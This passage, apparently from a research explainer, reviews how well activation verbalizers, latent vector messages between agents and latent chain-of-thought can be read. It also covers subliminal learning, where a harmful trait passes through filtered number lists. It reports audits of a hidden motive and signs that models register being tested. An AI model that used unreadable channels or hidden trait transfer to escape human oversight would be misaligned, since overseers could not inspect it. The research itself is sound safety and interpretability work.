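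In an alternative method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the explanation and a copy of the activation with random noise added, and it has to remove the noise. Suppose the true activation points right, at (1, 0), and the noisy copy is at (0.55, 0.5), roughly between right and up. With the noise level in the paper's example, the probabilities are 51% for right and 44% for up, with little left for the other two directions. The best estimate is then about (0.48, 0.41), which has a squared error of 0.44. If the explanation includes the word "horizontal", it rules out up, which moves the estimate to about (0.91, 0) and reduces the error to 0.01, so the explanation earns a reward for excluding a possibility.

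The full reward adds up such errors over many noise levels:

*R* = −½ ∫ E[ ‖ε − ε̂‖² ] dλ,

where ε is the noise that the program added, ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of it, and λ is the logarithm of the ratio of signal to noise. Averaged over all four directions, a correct "horizontal" or "vertical" raises this reward by about ln 2, or 0.69, which is the amount of information gained by halving the possibilities.

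The table compares Flow-NLA with autoencoders that the researchers trained in the ordinary way.

| Target model | Training | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Questions answered correctly | Writing faults per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 83.7% | 79.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 80.3% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary | 77.8% | 84.2% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 83.8% | 0.89 |
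| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Ordinary | 81.3% | 77.5% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 78.4% | 0.75 |

False claims became less common and the explanations remained about as useful, but most claims were still false for every model. Flow-NLA mostly prevented the increase in false claims that ordinary training causes, and did little to reduce the errors present at the start. The new reward, like the old one, is given for predicting the activation, so it can still reinforce a false phrase that helps the prediction. According to the paper, differences in how the models were run make it hard to attribute the whole improvement to the new reward.

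### The activation or the verbalizer's own knowledge

Even a true explanation may not have come from the activation. If a model reads a text about the United States and a verbalizer answers that the currency is the dollar, the activation might have contained the dollar, or it might have contained only the country and the verbalizer, which is itself a language model, supplied the currency from its own knowledge.

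Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on earlier methods like LatentQA and Patchscopes. They used six sets of questions from earlier evaluations of verbalizers, on topics such as countries' currencies and athletes' sports. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the original text and the question, but no activations. With Llama-3.1-8B, the LatentQA verbalizer and the ordinary copy both averaged 64%. With Ministral-8B, the verbalizer averaged 61% and the ordinary copy 68%. The Patchscopes verbalizers averaged only 38% and 27%. A good score on these questions therefore does not show that a verbalizer has recovered anything from the activations except the input text.

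Li and colleagues next trained a separate model to recover the input text from the activations, and passed the recovered text to an ordinary language model. The language model correctly answered 82% of the currency questions and 76% of the sports questions, compared with 79% and 84% for the LatentQA verbalizer. A verbalizer could therefore get most of its score by reconstructing the text and answering from its own knowledge. In a further experiment, Li and colleagues arranged for the verbalizer and the target model to have different knowledge. The verbalizers often gave answers that came from their own knowledge and were absent from the target model's.

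*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports the same problem with activation oracles. On three tasks where recovering nearby text could not help, the oracles did no better than chance or only slightly better. When an oracle was asked to read the answer to an arithmetic problem from activations recorded before the model had written it, it gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was.

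However, verbalizers can report something that only the target model has learned, at least when the secret is a single word and researchers ask for it. The oracle that identified a model's secret word could not have got the word from its own training, because Anthropic had trained it on the original model, before that model learned the secret.

None of these experiments used a natural language autoencoder, but the verbalizer in such an autoencoder also starts as a copy of the target model. Anthropic's audit of a model with a hidden motive would have been a cleaner test if the autoencoder had started from the unaltered model.

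### Hypotheses that nobody can check

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the explanations only as a source of hypotheses. A high error rate matters less when the hypotheses are easy to check. With the replies in Russian, checking was easy, and the explanations only had to suggest where to look.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this defence fails where the tool is most needed. They separate the part of an explanation that identifies an activation from the part that describes what the activation does. Suppose an explanation mentions words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the apologetic words. If someone replaced the rest with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the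 extent that the new words changed the reconstructed vector.

They contrast this with an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found an internal component that seemed to stand for Texas and swapped it for one that seemed to stand for California. The model then answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the researchers had misunderstood what the component did, the answer probably would not have changed to Sacramento. The experiment could therefore have refuted their explanation, whereas a false explanation can still get a good reconstruction score.

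Researchers can run experiments like this for ordinary behaviour, such as which city a model will name. But they have no independent record of whether a model believes it is being tested or has a hidden goal. Making evaluations more realistic lowered the number of explanations that mentioned a test. According to Šekrst and Geld, this shows that something inside the model differs between tests and real use, but the difference might be a response to artificial wording or a benchmark's format rather than a belief about being tested.

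The objection is strong for any single explanation of a model in use but weaker for the method as a whole, because researchers can plant a motive in a model and check whether an autoencoder reveals it, as Anthropic did. A motive that arises by accident may still be harder to read than a planted one.

Šekrst and Geld propose that developers report identifying and descriptive claims separately, publish the error rate for the claims they can check, and assume that the rate for the others is at least as high. For important descriptive claims, they suggest a test based on the editing method from the rhyme experiment. If changing the claim does not change the reconstruction, the claim should count as unverified. If the reconstruction does change, researchers can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and see whether the model behaves as the claim predicts.

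Based on Dingeto's audit, about 98% of specific claims would fail at the first step. A claim that passed both steps would still need care because, as with the rabbit and the mouse, such an edit can steer the model regardless of who wrote the explanation.

Denamganaï suggests an experiment that could show whether a verbalizer uses the activation it is given. Researchers would alter a model's activations while it read a fixed transcript, so that the same text went with two different internal states. Anyone who guessed the state from the transcript alone would be right half the time, so a verbalizer that did better would have to be using the activation. The researchers would first need to confirm that they had produced the intended states, for instance by having someone judge what the model wrote next.

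## What language models pass to one another in vectors and in training data

Unlike an activation that stays inside one model, a vector that one language model sends to another in place of text has a receiver. Researchers can replace the message, keep everything else the same and observe what the receiver does. This can show whether the message's content affects the receiver, but not what the message means. If the content has no effect, there is little to translate.

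### Averaged words, hidden states and caches

Agents built on language models normally write to one another in ordinary text, picking one token at a time from those they consider probable. Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, objected that picking one token discards everything else the model had considered. In their example, a model working on an arithmetic problem wrote 9 and so lost the information that 6, the correct digit, had also been a candidate. Their system, CIPHER, sends an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by probability:

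message = Σ *p*(token) × embedding(token).

A person can read such a message by replacing each vector with the nearest token, but this discards the probabilities of the other tokens, which the method was designed to keep. Suppose the embedding of "9" is (1, 0), that of "6" is (0, 1), and the model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. The message is their weighted average, (0.6, 0.4), which is closer to "9", so the reader sees only "9", as in ordinary text.

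Later systems send vectors from deeper inside the model. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Interlat, in which one agent writes a plan and sends its hidden states, the last-layer activations from which it predicted each word. The receiving agent learns to use these states during training, with the help of a small added network.

Other systems send an attention cache. As a language model processes text, it stores two vectors for each token at each layer, a key and a value, which it uses to retrieve information about that token later. An agent that receives another's cache can continue much as if it had processed the same text itself. Cache-to-Cache (Fu et al., 2025) trains a network to convert one model's cache into a form that a different model can use.

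LatentMAS needs no training, but its agents must all be copies of one model. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, arranged four agents in a sequence: a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver. The first three write nothing. Each takes its latest hidden state *h*, converts it into a new input vector *r*, and processes *r* as if it were the next word. After up to 80 such steps, the agent passes its whole cache to the next one, and the solver writes the answer. (Models can also reason in vectors without any partner.)

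The conversion is necessary because a model's last layer produces vectors suited to scoring the next token, while its first layer expects token embeddings. LatentMAS uses

*r* = *hW*,

where *W* is a fixed matrix. Each token has an output vector, which the model uses to score it, and an input vector, its embedding. Zou and colleagues choose the *W* that brings the output vectors as close as possible to the input vectors, by minimising

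‖*W*_out *W* − *W*_in‖²,

where *W*_out and *W*_in list the two sets of vectors. Suppose a model had only two tokens, "rain" with output vector (1, 0) and input vector (0, 2), and "dry" with output vector (0, 1) and input vector (2, 0). The best *W* would swap the two numbers and double them. A hidden state of (0.8, 0.2), which favours "rain", would become (0.4, 1.6), which is close to the input vector for "rain".

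### Bandwidth and speed

The usual argument for latent messages is that vectors can hold much more information than words. Du and colleagues cite figures of about 15 bits for a token and 40,000 bits for a hidden state. These are easy to reproduce, since choosing one of 32,000 tokens conveys at most log₂ 32,000 ≈ 15 bits, and 2,500 numbers of 16 bits each take up 40,000 bits. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of such systems, puts the gap at three to four orders of magnitude.

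Zou and colleagues get a smaller ratio from a different assumption. They suppose that a hidden state of *d* numbers combines *d* independent features, each of which can be positive, negative or absent. There are then 3^*d* possible states, and expressing one of them in text takes at least

*d* log 3 / log |*V*|

tokens, where |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. For Qwen3-4B, an open model with 2,560 numbers per state and about 152,000 tokens, this comes to 236 tokens.

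Both calculations give a capacity, the most information a message could contain. A high-resolution scan of a blank page also takes up millions of bits, though it contains almost no information. Zou and colleagues prove that passing a cache loses nothing, because a receiver given the sender's cache computes exactly what it would have if it had processed the same inputs itself. The copy is therefore accurate, but the receiver may still not use it.

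Speed is a more straightforward argument for exchanging vectors. On competition mathematics, LatentMAS needed fewer than 50 latent steps, while agents exchanging text typically produced more than 20,000 tokens. Zou and colleagues report that LatentMAS ran about four times as fast as text-based agents across all their tests.

The original papers also report that latent messages usually make agents more accurate.

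| System | What an agent sends | Reported accuracy compared with text |
|---|---|---|
| CIPHER | Averaged token embeddings | 0.5 to 5.0 points higher |
| Interlat | Hidden states | 70.5% against 67.1% on household tasks in a text game; 36.9% against 38.4% on mathematics |
| Cache-to-Cache | A converted attention cache | About 3% to 5% higher |
| LatentMAS | An attention cache with latent steps | 2.8% higher on average |

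Some of these gains are small given the number of test questions. CIPHER raised one model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 64.8% to 66.0%, a difference of two or three questions on a 200-question test.

### Sending the wrong message

Even a reliable gain would not show that the receiver had learned anything from the message. Additional vectors give the receiver more to compute with, and a cache also contains the sender's instructions. To separate these effects from the message's content, Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, gave the receiver a message that the sender had produced for a different question. Such a message has the normal form but the wrong content. The total effect of communication then splits into two parts:

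(right − none) = (wrong − none) + (right − wrong),

where each word stands for the receiver's accuracy with that message. The first part is the effect of getting any message of this kind, and the second is the effect of getting the one about the right question.

They applied this test to LatentMAS with two sizes of Qwen3. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH-500 contains harder ones, and ARC-Challenge contains science questions. Effects are in percentage points.

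| Questions | Model | Total effect | Effect of any message | Effect of the right content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen3-4B | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

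More than half of the 15-point gain on MATH-500 would have occurred even if the sender had been working on a different problem. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, receiving a message lowered the agent's score by 6 points, and the right content raised it by 5. These effects nearly cancel, so comparing only the totals would make communication seem to have done almost nothing.

The samples were small. The MATH-500 test for Qwen3-4B ran each of 60 problems once, so 15 points is nine problems. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of content runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points. For Qwen3-8B, none of the three content effects clearly differs from zero.

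Useful content can also come from the receiver itself. Zhang and Emu had the receiver produce its own latent message with the same amount of computation. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B scored 2 points higher with its own message than with the sender's, although the difference could be due to chance.

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) ran a similar test on a larger scale in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, with 500 questions and five repetitions for each combination of model and benchmark. In all seven combinations that used Qwen3 models, they ruled out an effect of content as large as 2.8 points, the average advantage over text that Zou and colleagues had reported. The largest effect they found was 1.52 points, for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K.

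On medical exam questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 14.7 points, while replacing it with the cache for another question lowered it by 0.4. Someone who had tried only the zeros would have wrongly attributed about 14 of those points to the message's content. Lowe and colleagues had warned of this kind of mistake in work on simpler agents.

### When the receiver needs the message

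In these benchmarks, the receiver also sees the question and can often answer it alone. Cheng and colleagues therefore built a test that the receiver could not answer alone. The sender read four invented facts, each pairing a name with a signal word, such as "invyqqz" with "zevrlel". The receiver saw only a question about which of the four names went with a given word.

Qwen3-8B answered all 1,500 questions correctly with the sender's cache. With a cache from a list that did not contain the answer, it got 23% to 25% right, about chance. With the cache for another question, it got 11% right, and about 64% of its answers matched the correct answer to that other question. The receiver evidently relied on the cache even when it was wrong.

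LatentMAS can therefore carry precise facts from one agent to another, but on ordinary benchmarks the receiver gains little from them. The same test gave different results for two other systems. With the released version of Cache-to-Cache, the receiver answered correctly 23% of the time whether it had the right cache or the wrong one, so Cheng and colleagues detected no transfer of these facts. A converter might still convey familiar facts better than invented names. With KVComm, which passes on only some of the layers, the receiver answered correctly 32% of the time with the right cache and 23% with the wrong one.

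### The vectors and the prompts around them

A wrong message still comes with the earlier agents' prompts. *LatentLens* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the prompts from that of the latent steps by keeping the planner, critic and refiner prompts in the cache and leaving out the latent steps. It tested LatentMAS on seven benchmarks with 20 latent steps per agent. The table gives average accuracy.

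| What the answering agent had | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 77.06% | 79.14% |
| The other agents' prompts | 79.16% | 81.64% |
| Prompts and latent steps | 72.92% | 64.20% |
| Prompts and latent steps, without *W* | 73.69% | 81.47% |
| Prompts and zeros in place of the vectors | 78.93% | 82.59% |
| Prompts and random vectors | 43.18% | 81.43% |
| Prompts and messages in text | 80.56% | 82.99% |

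The prompts improved both models' results, but adding the vectors lowered them. The prompts alone did better than LatentMAS even on some benchmarks where LatentMAS beat a single agent, a result that could seem to show successful communication. The losses were greatest in programming. On one set of 378 tasks, Qwen3-8B's unusable outputs, such as code with syntax errors, rose from 35 to 207.

For Qwen3-8B, most of the damage came from the matrix *W*. The two-token example had an exact solution, but a real model has many more tokens than numbers in each vector, so one matrix usually cannot match them all. Yang and colleagues measured the remaining error as

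‖*W*_out *W* − *W*_in‖ / ‖*W*_in‖.

This error was 0.919 for Qwen3-8B. A matrix of zeros, which would erase every message, has an error of 1, so *W* barely improved on it. LatentMAS then rescales each vector to the normal length of an embedding, so even a badly converted vector reaches the model at full strength. Without *W*, accuracy returned to 81.47%. Random vectors did just as well, so there is no sign that the intact vectors added anything useful.

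Qwen3-4B uses the same vectors for input and output, so *W* changes almost nothing, and leaving it out made little difference. But accuracy fell as the number of latent steps grew, from an average of 79.45% with one step per agent to 64.29% with 80. Yang and colleagues suspect that the later vectors contain less and less about the question while keeping the length of a normal input vector, though they did not measure this directly.

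These results conflict with those of Zou and colleagues, who found that *W* raised accuracy. They reported 74.6% for Qwen3-8B on the programming tasks where Yang and colleagues measured 26.5%. Zou and colleagues tuned their settings, including the number of steps, while Yang and colleagues used 20 steps and a single random seed for their main comparison. The single-agent baselines also differ. On medical questions, Qwen3-8B alone scored 53.0% in the earlier study and 75.3% in the later one. The earlier study limited answers to 4,096 tokens and the later one to 8,192. If the lower limit cut off many of the single agent's answers, it would have exaggerated the benefit of adding more agents.

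### Channels that learn to carry content

Zhang and Emu, and Yang and colleagues, ran their experiments on LatentMAS, which feeds a model vectors that it was not trained to use. Their results may not apply to systems whose agents are trained to exchange vectors, such as Interlat. In their original paper on Interlat, Du and colleagues swapped messages between tasks and found that the whole benefit of a message depended on its content. On familiar household tasks, an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 70.48% of the time with the right message, 61.43% with a message from another task and 62.14% with no message.

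On unfamiliar tasks, the same agent succeeded 65.42% of the time with the right message, 61.94% with a message from another task, and 64.93% with random vectors that had the same mean and covariance as real messages. The random vectors therefore worked almost as well as the right message. The difference was larger for an agent based on LLaMA3.1-8B, which succeeded 70.90% of the time with the right message and 64.93% with random vectors. Whether Interlat's messages convey much about a new task thus seems to depend on the model.

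The clearest evidence that agents can learn to use latent content comes from diffusion language models, which repeatedly revise a partly hidden answer instead of writing it from left to right. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) trained two of these agents to exchange messages of four vectors, giving each agent one of the two facts needed to answer a science question. The receiver answered correctly 80.8% of the time with the message for that question, 72.6% with no message and 46.8% with a message from another question.

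In a simpler lookup task, researchers changed a fact that only the sender could see. The receiver switched to the answer that followed from the new fact in 72.9% of cases. The researchers conclude that it is possible to show that the vectors carry content relevant to the decision without translating them.

That content may be very simple, though. For the science questions, part of the training rewarded the sender's network for preserving the label of the correct answer, one of eight options. A message that meant only "option C", with nothing about the fact behind it, could have these effects. A swap test shows that messages about different questions differ in useful ways, but not whether a message contains only the answer's label or an argument for it.

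### Attempts to read latent messages

LatentMAS has a debug mode that converts an agent's latent steps into text so that developers can trace errors. Zou and colleagues show that these latent vectors occupy nearly the same region of the embedding space as the words of agents that answer the same questions in text, and they offer this as evidence that the vectors are meaningful. The overlap shows that the vectors resemble the model's usual ones, but not what any single vector means.

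Yang and colleagues made a more limited attempt but checked the results more rigorously. They trained simple classifiers to identify the subject of a science question from an agent's vectors, then tested them on questions not used in training. Using 20 latent steps from the planner in Qwen3-8B, the classifiers scored 62 out of 100 for the broad field (physics, chemistry or biology) and 23 for the subfield, such as organic chemistry. With no information, they would have scored 22 and 6. When the same agent wrote in text, classifiers using its first 20 hidden states scored 95 and 62. A reader could therefore often learn a question's field from the latent steps, but much less about the question itself.

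This is a poor basis for a full translation, since a verbalizer could make up a plausible plan for the problem from the field alone.

Another approach keeps the important part of the message in words. In Mou, Wang and colleagues' *HyLaT* (2026), each agent sends six vectors followed by a short text with its conclusion. Across eight sets of questions, these agents scored an average of 57.8% and generated 72 tokens per question, compared with 58.4% and 505 tokens for agents trained to write everything out. The reasons behind a conclusion are in the vectors, which Mou and colleagues acknowledge are still highly challenging to decode. They found that agents attend to one another's vectors, but note that attention patterns are not causal explanations.

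Researchers could use the invented facts in Cheng and colleagues' test to check an English translation of the cache. They would give the receiver the translation in its prompt, instead of giving it the cache, and see whether its answers stayed the same. A correct translation should pass, because Qwen3-8B also answered every question correctly when its prompt contained the sender's list. The same check would be nearly useless on the medical questions, because accuracy barely changed even when the receiver got the cache for a different question.

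### A preference passed on in numbers

A message in readable text can also have an effect that no reader would expect. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained one language model, the student, on text from another, the teacher. Developers often do this to give a new model the abilities of an existing one.

The teacher was a copy of GPT-4.1 nano instructed to love owls. The researchers gave it a few numbers and asked it to continue the list. They discarded every reply that contained anything other than a short list of numbers in the required format. They then trained the student, a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining replies and asked it for its favourite animal in many different ways. It chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Results were similar for other animals.

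In the main control, the teacher produced numbers without any instruction about owls. Students trained on these numbers showed no comparable change, so training on numbers alone did not cause the effect.

Undesirable traits can spread in the same way. The researchers took a teacher that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code, had it produce numbers, and removed those with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to ordinary open-ended questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model and less than 1% for students of a normal teacher.

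Several results count against the idea that the numbers spell out "owl" in a private code that a clever enough reader could break. Language models that examined the data could not detect the trait. The student did not pick up the preference when the number lists were put in its prompt, where it could read them as a message, but only when it was trained on them.

The student also had to start from a model similar to the teacher's. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano generally did not affect students based on other models, such as Qwen2.5-7B. Preferences did pass in both directions between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share the same starting point. If the lists had contained an ordinary message about owls, other capable models should have been able to learn from it too.

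### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect with a theorem about a single small step of training. The teacher and student start with the same parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. A small step Δ in the teacher's parameters then strengthens its preference for owls. If *J* is the matrix that gives each parameter's effect on the model's outputs for an unrelated input, such as a list of numbers, the teacher's outputs for that input change by about *J*Δ.

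The student learns to copy these outputs. If training reduces the squared difference between the student's outputs and the teacher's, the student's parameters move in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's step is

Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = ‖*J*Δ‖²,

which is a square and so can never be negative. The student moves partly in the direction that made the teacher like owls, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the input was about.

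A toy model has two parameters, *a* and *b*. Its liking for owls is 3*a* + *b*, and its output for a list of numbers is *a* + 2*b*. Changing the teacher's parameters by (0.3, 0.1) increases its liking for owls and also raises its output for the list by 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Training the student to match that output moves its parameters in the direction 0.5 × (1, 2) = (0.5, 1). The student's liking for owls therefore rises in proportion to 3 × 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, although nothing in its training concerned owls.

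Suppose another student starts from different parameters, and its preference for owls is *a* − 2*b*. The same training moves its parameters in the direction (0.5, 1), so its preference for owls changes in proportion to 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. The student learns to continue the list in the same way, but that preference weakens. With unrelated starting parameters, training could strengthen or weaken the preference, so there is no reason to expect it to carry over.

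The theorem assumes one small training step and a student that copies the teacher's exact outputs. Real students train for many steps on sampled and filtered text, so the theorem only partly explains the experiments. Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. A student trained only to copy the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise could then recognise more than half of real digits. This training failed when the student and teacher had started with different parameters.

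### Which numbers carry the preference

In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) later looked for the signal in the numbers themselves. They found that making a model more likely to write "owl" also makes it more likely to write certain numbers, such as 087. In reverse, telling the model that it loves the number 087 makes it more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. They call such pairs entangled tokens. Such a pair comes close to a dictionary entry, but only for a particular model, because owls and the number 087 have no connection in the world.

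Entangled tokens cannot be the whole explanation, because Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025) that preferences could pass to a student without them. They traced most of the effect to a few places in the data where teachers with different preferences would have written different tokens. After "412, 388", for example, a teacher that loves owls might continue with 651 and one that loves dolphins with 207. When they excluded these places from training, the preference mostly failed to transfer.

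They also found that small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, usually suppressed the effect. Someone with both teachers could locate the tokens that matter by comparing what each would write, but the lists alone give no reason to connect 651 with an owl.

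## Reasoning in vectors and reasoning in text that drifts from English

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, known as a chain of thought, usually improves the answer, and people can read it. The agents in LatentMAS instead fed their own hidden states back in as input, then passed on their caches. A single model can also reason this way, without sending the vectors to another model.

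### Feeding a hidden state back in

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, built a system of this kind called Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought. An ordinary model uses its last hidden state *h* to choose a token, whose embedding becomes its next input. Coconut leaves out the choice of token:

- ordinary reasoning: next input = embedding(chosen token)
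- Coconut: next input = *h*

A special token after the question starts this mode. After a fixed number of vectors (six in the main tests), another token switches the model back to text for the answer.

Unlike the models in LatentMAS, Coconut's model is trained in stages to use hidden states as input. It first trains on solutions with every step written out. The researchers then replace the first step with one or two vectors, then the first two steps, and so on until only the answer is left in words. Training scores the model only on the remaining text, so a vector that replaces "10 × 3 = 30" doesn't have to represent 30, as long as it helps the model continue correctly. Hao and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since the model might find a better representation than words. But a translator who uses the removed step as the vector's meaning is only guessing at what the vector contains.

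The researchers tested GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on school mathematics and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories.

| How the model learned and reasoned | Mathematics | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| Same stages, with a fixed "pause" token instead of vectors | 24.1% | 96.6% |
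| Same stages, with nothing in place of the steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |

On ProsQA, Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points, but so did a model trained in the same stages without the vectors. The vectors helped more in mathematics, though Coconut still scored below written reasoning there.

### A search through the categories

In a ProsQA puzzle, the model gets a list of statements such as "Every grimpus is a rorpus" and has to work out which of two categories Alex belongs to by finding a chain of statements that leads from Alex to one of them. To read Coconut's vectors, Hao and colleagues switched the model back to text early and measured the probability it assigned to each category as the next word.

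In their example, Alex is directly a lempus, a sterpus, a zhorpus and a grimpus. After one vector, the model gave "lempus" the highest probability, 33%. After two, it gave 87% to "rorpus", which follows from grimpus and not from lempus. The researchers concluded that the model had kept several branches open and dropped the bad ones later, as in a breadth-first search, which explores all branches one level at a time. A model that reasons in text has to pick one branch as soon as it names a category.

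The probabilities fit this account, but a model that was simply uncertain after one vector would also spread its probability over several categories. On math problems, the researchers converted a vector directly into tokens, much as the logit lens does, and often found intermediate values from the calculation.

### Finding the steps of a known solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, first tested whether the models needed their vectors at all. They studied two systems, Coconut and CODI. In CODI, a model learns to match the hidden states of a version that writes out its reasoning. They trained GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B versions of each system and made them answer after zero to six vectors.

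On two sets of logic puzzles, including ProsQA, models trained to reason in vectors could usually reach the same answer without using any vectors. Models that reasoned in text needed 47% to 98% of their written reasoning to reach theirs. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also used the same data to train models that could answer immediately, after reasoning in vectors, or after reasoning in text. On the logic puzzles, immediate answers were within 0.4 percentage points of the accuracy of answers with vectors, so the models could do without any search the vectors seemed to show.

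The models did use their vectors in mathematics, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched those vectors for the steps of a solution. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and the model has to work out how long 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus will take her. The steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. When they converted Coconut's vectors to tokens, the most probable token was 30 for one vector, 40 for a later one and 70 for the last.

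To do this on a large scale, they took the ten most probable tokens for each vector and had a program work backwards from the answer, checking that each step's numbers appeared before its result. Among problems that Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly, the program found a complete known solution 93% of the time, compared with 65% to 71% for the other three models. In these tests, the program could also take numbers from the question, which a model has no need to store. When it couldn't, the share was 65% for Coconut on GPT-2 and only 8% to 17% for the others, whose vectors mostly held results.

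With ten tokens per vector, a program might find almost any set of numbers, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also searched for solutions to other problems of the same length. The program found even the best of five such solutions only 2% to 8% of the time, so the method alone does not explain the high figures. When a model answered incorrectly, the program still found a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time.

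A second program did not need a known solution. It took the most probable number for a vector as the result of a step and listed the calculations that could have produced it. It then changed a number in the question and checked whether the step's result changed as expected. For instance, if a crossword took 11 minutes, the 30 should become 33. The program tried three such changes for every step, on 460 problems chosen to suit the method. For Coconut on GPT-2, it recovered a whole solution for 93% of correct answers if at least one change per step had to work, and for 67% if all three did. It recovered solutions much less often for wrong answers and for Coconut on the larger Llama model.

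This check rules out some false readings, since a number unrelated to the crosswords would not change when the question did. But the check alters only the question and does not edit the vectors directly, so a number could change with the question and still play no part in the answer, like the messages that Lowe and colleagues' agents sent and ignored. Dilgren and Wiegreffe accept this and describe the recovered solutions as plausible hypotheses.

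### The same patterns without the mechanism

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, asked whether these readings depend on the feedback that defines Coconut. One comparison model went through Coconut's training stages but received fixed pause tokens as input instead of hidden states. Another kept the feedback but trained with the stages partly mixed up. Most of the experiments used GPT-2.

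On ProsQA, the model with pause tokens showed the same apparent search as Coconut. The model with mixed stages showed the reverse, with the probability of the right categories falling with depth. The pattern therefore seems to come from the order of training. In arithmetic, numbers from the written solution appeared more often in the pause model than in CODI, even though the pause model solved far fewer problems. These numbers may well be part of a calculation, since a pause position can also hold an intermediate result, but finding them does not explain why one system does better than another.

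Removing the vectors confirmed how much depends on the task.

| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA without vectors or pauses | Arithmetic | Arithmetic without vectors or pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

Coconut lost most of its arithmetic without the vectors, while the version with mixed stages got better. Removal is a crude test, though, as Lowe and colleagues had warned about deleting messages. Aswal and colleagues also ran a model on the wrong question and then restored the internal states it would have had on the right one, at chosen positions only. They measured how far this brought back the original output:

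recovery = 1 − KL(restored) / KL(wrong question),

where each KL divergence compares the model's word probabilities with those for the right question. A recovery of 1 is complete and 0 is none. On ProsQA, restoring the vectors recovered nothing. In arithmetic, restoring all of them together worked better than restoring the question for Coconut, its mixed version and CODI, although single vectors had little effect.

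The vectors influence the answer in arithmetic, and some of them can be read as numbers, but neither study shows that those numbers affect the answer. Neither changed the 30 in Carmen's vector to 33 to see whether the answer moved from 70 to 73. Aswal and colleagues advise treating the vectors as hidden computation rather than a hidden explanation.

The successes also came from problems whose steps people already knew. Coconut and CODI both learned from written solutions, and without the training stages that supplied these solutions, Coconut did no better than a model that answered immediately. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that this training may explain their results, and that the same methods could fail on a model that learned to reason in vectors with less help from human text. Both studies also used small models and only six vectors. Someone interpreting thousands of vectors about an unsolved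 problem would have no list of correct steps to look for.

### Reasoning that turns into gibberish

Written reasoning can also become hard to read. Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, which doesn't constrain the wording of the reasoning, just as the wording was unconstrained for the agents that learned to call a child a "punk".

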